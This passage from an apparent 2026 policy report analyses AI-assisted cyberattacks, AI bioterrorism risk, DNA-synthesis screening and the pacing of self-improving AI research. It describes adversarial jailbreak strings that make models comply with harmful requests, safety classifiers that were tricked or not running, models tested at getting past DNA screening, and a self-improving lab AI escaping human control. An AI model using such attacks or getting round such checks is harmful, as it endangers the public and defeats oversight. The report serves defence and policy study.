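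OpenAI later sought help from other organisations in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Over 120 companies signed it, including Microsoft and Google, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. The signatories want every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as a live incident, security firms to help operators of critical infrastructure install defences, governments to fund defences for those who can't afford them, and labs to supply models, money and training.

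The letter also proposes a sensible way to measure progress, by tracking how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work. But it sets no targets or deadlines and commits no signatory to a sum of money, so in a year it would be hard to tell whether any of them had kept to it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until the autumn, officials saw many more patches but no matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using frameworks that direct AI agents through each stage of a break-in. Security testers had designed these frameworks to probe their clients' systems, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones.

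The most widely discussed of these tools is Artex. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) added that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a count. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

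Reports of unauthorised access have risen sharply in Japan, but the figures don't measure AI directly. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks, lists 303 reports in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). The total for the previous fiscal year was 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

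The number of reports may overstate the number of leaks, because a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same one. A single break-in at a contractor with hundreds of clients could add hundreds of reports. The regulator's table also does not mention AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, and the timing fits the British and American warnings, but nobody has published a breakdown by cause.

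| Source | What it reports | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, Britain | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September | No figures |
| Privacy regulator, Japan | Reports of unauthorised access up about fivefold per day from September to early October | Double counting; how many attacks involved AI |
| FBI, United States | AI-enabled campaigns since at least October | No count and no named victims |

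The evidence for a rise is good, although its size is unknown. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with noisy, easily detected tools, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since defences at the target work against AI-assisted attacks. But it counts against their expectation that defenders will have time, because the tools spread among attackers within months, while many organisations had left the weaknesses open for years.

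Good security practice may not be enough for much longer. On 1 December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had designed with the NCSC to use many of the recommended defences, with no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took over the network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

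The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was monitoring or defending the network and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than the testers had intended. The NCSC said the results were not proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It still expects open models, whose safeguards a lab cannot switch back on, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

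The NCSC now advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and to patch the rest within hours. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. If attackers need a week to build an attack from a published patch, the share of machines still exposed when they strike is

0.5^(7/10) ≈ 62%.

If AI cuts the attackers' time from a week to a day, the share rises to 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%. Even to get back to 62%, which is already uncomfortably high, the organisations would have to fix half of the remaining machines every 34 hours.

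### Who pays for resilience

Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars relied on its code. Each company would have benefited from better maintenance no matter which of them paid for it. After the flaw became public, a group of technology companies pledged about $3.9 million over three years. The CVE catalogue, by contrast, depends heavily on one funder. In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE to run the catalogue came within hours of lapsing before CISA extended it.

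The largest new sum for cyberdefence is the $1 billion that OpenAI committed on 3 September 2026 through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The commitment covers subsidised access to the company's security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Operators of essential services in the United States get priority, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Some of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products rather than cash, and the discount may also win the company long-term customers. A water utility with one overworked technician needs a second technician more than a cheaper subscription, so the training and hands-on support may be the most valuable part.

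The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, lists AI resilience as one of its three initial programmes. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and resilience together, without saying how much would go to each. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it can afford to give more when OpenAI does well. But it is not an obvious funder for work that might conclude people should use fewer of OpenAI's products.

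Governments have the strongest reason to pay for defences outside the labs, since everyone benefits. They could recover some of the cost through a levy on frontier labs in proportion to revenue, which would stop any lab from leaving its rivals to pay. A public fund could also pay for things no lab would sell, such as staff for the maintainers of free software, replacements for old hospital equipment, and tests of whether the labs' defensive tools work.

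### Where the comparison breaks down

Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a length check that anyone could read and test, but a model has no corresponding line of code to correct. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, described strings of near-gibberish that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The researchers computed the strings on open models, and many of them also worked on commercial products from several companies. A company could easily block those particular strings, but the researchers' program could produce new ones. A lab can retrain the model or add a filter and then measure how much rarer the failure has become, but it can't show that the failure is gone.

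AI is easier to repair in one respect. When a model runs on a lab's servers, one update reaches every user at once, and nobody has to wait two months for the slowest 3%. Open-weight models lose this advantage because nobody can recall them. Similarly, GitHub stopped offering the Artex tool on 8 October, but that clearly didn't stop it from spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

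Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarised the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacking agent gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker. A defending agent often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch or a careless firewall rule can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

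The FBI's advice seems to contradict this, because it recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and have staff review the action afterwards. But Chismon's framework could reconcile the two. He would judge an automated action by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether someone can reverse it. Cancelling one employee's login scores well on all five, since at worst it inconveniences the employee, so an organisation could automate it immediately. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records scores worse, so the organisation could keep a person on call for that decision. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* likewise treats automated response as one of three uses of AI for defenders, alongside strengthening systems beforehand and detecting intrusions.

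Resilience also depends on defenders having tools roughly as good as the attackers'. They can have such tools when criminals use open models and a bank can buy a better one, but they would not if a lab's self-improving AI escaped human control before anyone outside the lab had access to anything comparable. Patched software and isolated networks might slow such a system down, but they would be a poor substitute for keeping it under control.

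Cybersecurity has been able to rely heavily on remedy, one of the three kinds of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe. Companies can restore data from backups, banks can refund stolen money, and websites can issue new keys. No remedy brings back people who have died in an engineered epidemic, so most of the work there has to go into prevention and early response. Screening of DNA orders and systems for detecting outbreaks would have to be running before the first attack, and the months of delay that a lab's safeguards can provide matter much more against epidemics than against theft.

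## Preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed, and its deadliest attacks used a nerve agent. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. The main worry about AI is that a model could give that scientist's level of skill to a group like Aum, or to somebody with far fewer resources.

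### Where someone could stop an attack

An attack has five broad stages, and different people can intervene at each.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Police and intelligence services; labs that see how people use their models | Investigate suspects; close accounts and alert the authorities |
| Knowledge | Frontier labs; research funders and journals | Make models refuse dangerous requests; hold back the riskiest findings |
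| Materials | Suppliers of synthetic DNA; makers of machines that produce it | Check customers and what they order |
| Laboratory work | Universities, companies and contract laboratories | Control access, supervise staff, ask what a client's project is for |
| Release | Health agencies, hospitals, vaccine makers | Detect the outbreak early, slow its spread, treat the sick |

An attacker has to get past every barrier before release, so even weak ones help. If each of the first four stopped half of the people who reached it, only one in 16 would get through. But trained biologists with laboratory jobs already have the knowledge and a place to work, so they would face only two of those barriers, and one in four would get through.

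Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had said it blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A lab can see what somebody asks a model over several months, which the police usually cannot. The lab has more trouble telling whether the person is working on a weapon or a vaccine, because much of the work is the same.

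### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

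Participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The five tasks, all with harmless materials, were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

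The main outcome was the share of people who completed the middle three tasks, which was 5.2% with AI (four of 77) and 6.6% without it (five of 76). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

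The models of mid-2025 probably did not transform what novices could do, but they may well have helped. The trial was too small to show whether they did. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

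Forecasters had also expected more. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records thought 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the skill, since most people who gain the skill will have no wish to cause an outbreak and the other barriers would remain.

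### Why written tests give a different answer

Participants in the trial had access to OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and those with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison.

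Part of the explanation is that an expert writing a test question includes the important details, while a beginner in a lab does not know which details matter and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Laboratory work also takes manual and observational skills that come with practice. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

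A small trial can also miss a large increase in the number of people able to finish a long project. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of planning the work correctly and a 40% chance of getting each of three practical steps right. The chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.4³, or about 2%. If a model raises the chance of a correct plan to 90%, the novice will look like an expert on a written test of planning, and the chance of finishing will rise to about 6%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, one or two would finish without AI and four or five with it. That difference could easily be luck, even though the model had tripled the number of people who could do the work.

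The models caused some of the failures in the trial. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis of the DNA task had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.

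This distinction matters because a new model can correct wrong advice immediately, while people develop manual skills slowly. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly written questions much better.

### What current models can do

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. By December 2026 the labs had replaced every model used in it. Later models are rarely worse at biology, so a finding of large uplift would still be useful, but a finding of little uplift goes out of date with the next release. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of current models, or any laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

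The newer evidence is mixed and comes mostly from computer-based tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on VCT, a test of practical virology questions on which experts average 21.6%. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT, but lower on two other biology tests.

Models are worse at designing complete experiments than at answering single questions. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could design a full experiment in molecular cloning, the routine work of copying and joining pieces of DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall, and given ten attempts it still failed 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a laboratory protocol. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, with mistakes that only an experienced biologist would catch. EconoTimes reported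 that UK AISI likewise found that models had improved at answering biology questions but struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. For now, this weakness offers more protection against beginners than against trained people, who can spot the errors and ask again.

Robots may make manual laboratory skill less of a barrier to bioterrorism. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble harmless DNA, and all three real experiments worked once the model had corrected its programming errors. Three runs of a standard procedure are weak evidence, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concluded that AI does not yet automate the whole process. Still, a person who can hire an automated laboratory may not need the skills that the trial's participants lacked, so these laboratories should check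 their clients as carefully as DNA suppliers do.

In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged it to be below the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic also placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold for novel weapons.

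Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Active Site trial is evidence against that claim for novices using 2025 models, because very few completed much simpler work even with the safeguards off. It doesn't show whether the claim holds for people with training. Repeating the trial with 2026 models, more participants, and some people with laboratory experience would be far more informative than another written test. Until someone does, it would be unwise for an AI lab to relax its safeguards based on the old result.

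### Safeguards at the labs

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of text, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concluded that such filtering slows or deters misuse but does not prevent it, because others can later alter the model. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

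Most labs therefore rely more on training the model to refuse and on classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and stop dangerous exchanges. Having both is useful because either can fail. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting past DNA screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the next version refused every request. With the full safeguards on, the classifiers had blocked these requests all along, so ordinary users were never exposed to the gap. But people sometimes trick classifiers, and for eleven months Anthropic's did not run on its contractors' platforms.

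SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI sent a corrected version a week later, well before the release on 17 November. Outside testing worked as it should in this case, though it depended on OpenAI being willing to give SecureBio access.

Safeguards that block too much get in the way of legitimate work. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards passed risky queries to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. For biologists, the share can be much higher. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 prompts, some dangerous, some suitable only for verified researchers, and some benign enough that anyone should be able to ask them. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026 and about 57% in early November. Testing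 only at launch would have missed this change, and could also miss one that lets dangerous answers through.

Vetted access is meant to keep biology safeguards from blocking legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms: Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to anyone, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use. OpenAI also trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of biology questions from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. But vetting an institution does not vet everyone who works there. The army laboratory in the anthrax case would have passed any check, so AI developers still need to monitor what approved users do.

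Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can train the refusals away, run the model without classifiers, and ignore the vetting. Only the filtering of training data still offers protection, and a determined user who has the missing data can train some of the removed knowledge back in. If open models trail the frontier by four to six months, the safeguards on a closed model delay misuse by about that long. The labs' frameworks set different biological thresholds, but even identical thresholds would not solve this problem. Those who control the physical materials needed for an attack therefore have to do more to prevent one.

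### How DNA screening works

Biologists usually buy synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. A careful supplier verifies the customer's identity and checks that their institution exists and that the order fits its research. It also runs software that compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask the customer to explain it, or refuse it and tell the authorities.

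Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009. In 2024 the White House issued a national framework for how suppliers should check customers and sequences. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesis machines, because a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier. The framework relied on the purchasing power of federally funded researchers, who were told to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

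California made the 2024 version compulsory through AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, three weeks after Lehane announced OpenAI's support for the bill. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a supplier or machine maker may produce in California, or sell to a customer there, only if it follows the framework and says so on a public website. Suppliers must do everything the framework says they "should" do. Most Californian laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, but requirements that the framework scheduled for 13 October 2026 or later will not apply under this law until October 2027.

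The California law recognizes only the September 2024 version of the federal screening standard, so a weaker federal replacement would not lower California's requirements. But the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt a better version, and screening needs frequent updates. The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year. That could ruin a small supplier, but a violator has to be caught first, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

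The law also relies on suppliers' own declarations. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped disguised fragments of a dangerous virus in an FBI-approved exercise. California could fund similar tests every year, using harmless sequences that the screening software should catch, and publish each supplier's score after the supplier has had time to fix any faults.

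### False alarms and suppliers that do not screen

Suppose customers place a million orders in a year and ten of them are malicious. Screening catches 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious orders | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 999,990 legitimate orders | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The screening catches nine or ten of the malicious orders, but only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. A reviewer could easily go months without seeing a real alarm, and start approving everything. If each alarm takes half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, the reviews cost $500,000 a year, or 50 cents an order. Society can afford that, but a supplier with thin margins may prefer to save the money and deliver faster than its rivals.

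Customer checks can reduce the number of flagged orders that experts must review. If suppliers automatically cleared flagged orders from institutions they knew well, and this removed 90% of the false alarms, experts would have about 1,000 left to review. But if one in ten of the malicious orders also came from a well-known institution, automatic clearance would let about one of them through. Suppliers could instead give flagged orders from these institutions a shorter review.

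Now suppose that suppliers with 5% of the market do not screen at all. If malicious customers picked suppliers at random, the other suppliers would still catch about nine of the ten malicious orders. But attackers have good reason to look for suppliers that don't screen. If half of them find one, five orders go through unexamined and screening catches 95% of the other five, so 5.25 malicious orders get through instead of 0.5. If all ten find one, screening stops none of their orders, and the suppliers that screen still have to review about 9,500 false alarms.

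Better screening software would help little while half the attackers avoid screening. Out of ten malicious orders, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop only 0.2 more, whereas getting the remaining suppliers to screen would stop nearly five more. Suppliers also need to report the orders they refuse to one another or to a central office, because otherwise a customer refused by one can try the next. If three suppliers each miss 5% of malicious orders independently, the chance that at least one of them misses a given order is 14%.

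### A flaw found and fixed together

Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can now design proteins that do the same job as a natural one with a different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations tested whether screening would detect such proteins. They used AI to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of harmful proteins, as computer files only, and ran them through four screening programs, some of which missed many of the redesigned versions.

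The team then followed security researchers' practice of coordinated disclosure. Before publishing, it worked with the programs' developers on upgrades and ran the test again. The upgraded tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The published paper left out details that could help an attacker, and a separate biosecurity organisation decides which researchers may see them. The process took about two years, compared with six days for the Heartbleed fix, partly because there was no established procedure for warning an entire industry about a biological flaw.

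The fix protects only the suppliers that install it, and nobody publishes how many have. Even with the fix, about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work still got through. The researchers made none of the proteins, and many of the designs might not have worked, so the true danger could be smaller than it appears from these figures.

The developers will need to repeat the exercise. Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of whether an AI agent can get past commercial screening software. This suggests that general-purpose models can now look for flaws in this software without a team of specialists, though it doesn't mean the result would be a working weapon. Screening companies should get early access to these models to look for flaws themselves, as software maintainers already do.

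### Detecting an outbreak and responding to it

Most tests for infectious disease detect a particular germ, so they miss any that nobody has thought to test for. Sequencing can detect those germs too. A laboratory reads large numbers of genetic fragments from a sample of sewage or aircraft wastewater, and software filters out the familiar ones. Analysts then search the rest for sequences that become more common week after week or show signs of having been engineered.

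A new virus would be hard to detect at first because it would make up a tiny part of the sample. If it accounted for one fragment in ten million, a laboratory that read ten million fragments would have a 37% chance of missing it. Reading 100 million would turn up about ten copies and almost never miss the virus, but the sequencing costs roughly ten times as much. AI can help by learning what a normal sample from each site looks like, so that analysts can focus on real anomalies. False alarms are again a problem. A network that took weekly samples at 500 sites and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise 26 false alarms a year, and each would need a second sample and a quick laboratory check before officials took measures such as closing schools.

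Early warning from sequencing is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, acting two weeks sooner means starting with about a seventh as many cases. The warning only helps if officials have decided in advance what they will do, because two weeks of debate after the alarm would use up the time gained.

AI also speeds up the design of vaccines and drugs, but design is rarely what takes longest. In January 2020 Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's sequence becoming public. Trials, manufacturing and review took another eleven months. An AI system that designed the same vaccine in an hour would have saved less than a week. AI could save more time by helping to develop vaccines against whole virus families before an outbreak, so that the early safety trials are already complete. Governments would also have to pay to keep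 factories ready between emergencies, because companies have little reason to do so alone.

Good masks, ventilation and air filters work against an airborne disease before anyone has identified it, and they are harder for an attacker to design around than a vaccine. They need little AI and no new science. Hospitals and essential workers would need to have them on hand when an outbreak is detected, because a week later every government would be trying to buy them.

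## Limiting the pace of AI that improves itself

A lab whose AI is improving itself already has the chips, models and staff it needs, so no supplier can stop it. Any limit has to come from the lab itself, or from rivals and governments that agree on one and enforce it. Both are forms of pacing, which means slowing, delaying or capping AI development so that safeguards can keep up.

### Assisting researchers and replacing them

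AI that assists researchers writes code, runs experiments people have chosen, and summarises the results. AI that runs research alone would also choose the questions, judge the answers and decide what to train next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, placed the labs between the two, at a stage where AI does most of the work and people supervise. Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without people but could do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

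Suppose people do a fifth of the work on a research project, and AI agents do the rest ten times as fast as people could. The project then takes

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%

of its original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents worked instantly, it would go only five times as fast. Once AI takes over the last fifth as well, that ceiling disappears. The last fifth probably includes deciding what to try and whether to believe a result, which is also where a person is most likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

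### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple model shows what could happen after that. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so AI can improve only through better software. Each doubling of capability makes the next one harder, because the easiest ideas have already been found, and the model assumes that the next one takes twice as much work. But the improved AI also works 2^*r* times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the last.

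*r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, compared with how quickly the research gets harder. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 7.4 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 13.8 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
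| Total time for five doublings (32-fold) | 47 months | 30 months | 17 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | 15 years | 5 years | 19.8 months |

When *r* is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into

6 / (1 − 2^(−0.5)) ≈ 20.5 months.

A lab could go from steady progress to a thousandfold gain in well under two years, with most of the doublings in the last few months, though nobody expects the doublings to continue forever. When *r* is 0.7, AI still does all the research, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

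Researchers who estimate *r* from past data usually define it slightly differently, as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This definition changes the ratio to 2^(1/*r* − 1) and moves the end point for *r* = 1.5 from 20.5 months to 29, but runaway growth still requires an *r* above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, presents ways to estimate such returns. Related work at the research group Epoch AI put *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for several other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. The published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether growth would run away.

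The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. Pachocki wrote that better algorithms have tended to come with access to more computing power, and if that continues, a lab with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could spend most of its time waiting for results. With *r* at 1.5, the eighth doubling would take 16 days, which is too short for a training run of several months. The value of *r* would also probably fall as software approached whatever limits exist. But real labs keep buying chips, which makes growth faster than in the model.

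### How much AI has sped up the labs

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The definition includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions and run experiments with much less supervision.

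Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In June the ratio had still been below one. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day. These figures measure effort, not the value of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to agents.

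Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in 2021–2025, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's models roughly tripled the speed of training code in a recurring test in May 2025 and increased it 52-fold in April 2026. AI is well suited to this task because a computer can score every attempt immediately.

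Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Taken literally, a claimed fourfold gain in productivity means that Anthropic would do as well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey at the company provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

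METR's later assessment, published on 5 November, is better because METR looked at results. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

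Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other labs may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, added that the tasks mostly had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. He also noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

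There is less evidence on whether AI can choose what to try, which people still mostly do. An article on the economics blog Noahpinion cites one promising result. Given five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. The comparison involved only two people and one problem, which the models did not choose, so it is weak evidence on whether AI could direct a whole research programme.

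AI is therefore speeding up research in at least one lab, perhaps to twice the earlier pace. That does not reveal *r*, because a single doubling is compatible with growth that soon levels off, and because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed while METR was measuring. It would be more useful to know whether the pace keeps rising faster than the labs' computing power and staffing can explain. Outsiders can check this only if the labs report the same figures every few months, and OpenAI has called for a law requiring them to disclose such progress.

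### The first calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The request is modest but sensible, because a lab that discovers runaway growth in progress will not have time to design a way to verify that everyone has stopped.

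In June, the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, had already set out conditions for a pause. All the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The institute loosely based this approach on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic said at the time that a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead. By November it was delaying a model without other labs doing the same, so it evidently no longer treats those conditions as necessary for a short delay.

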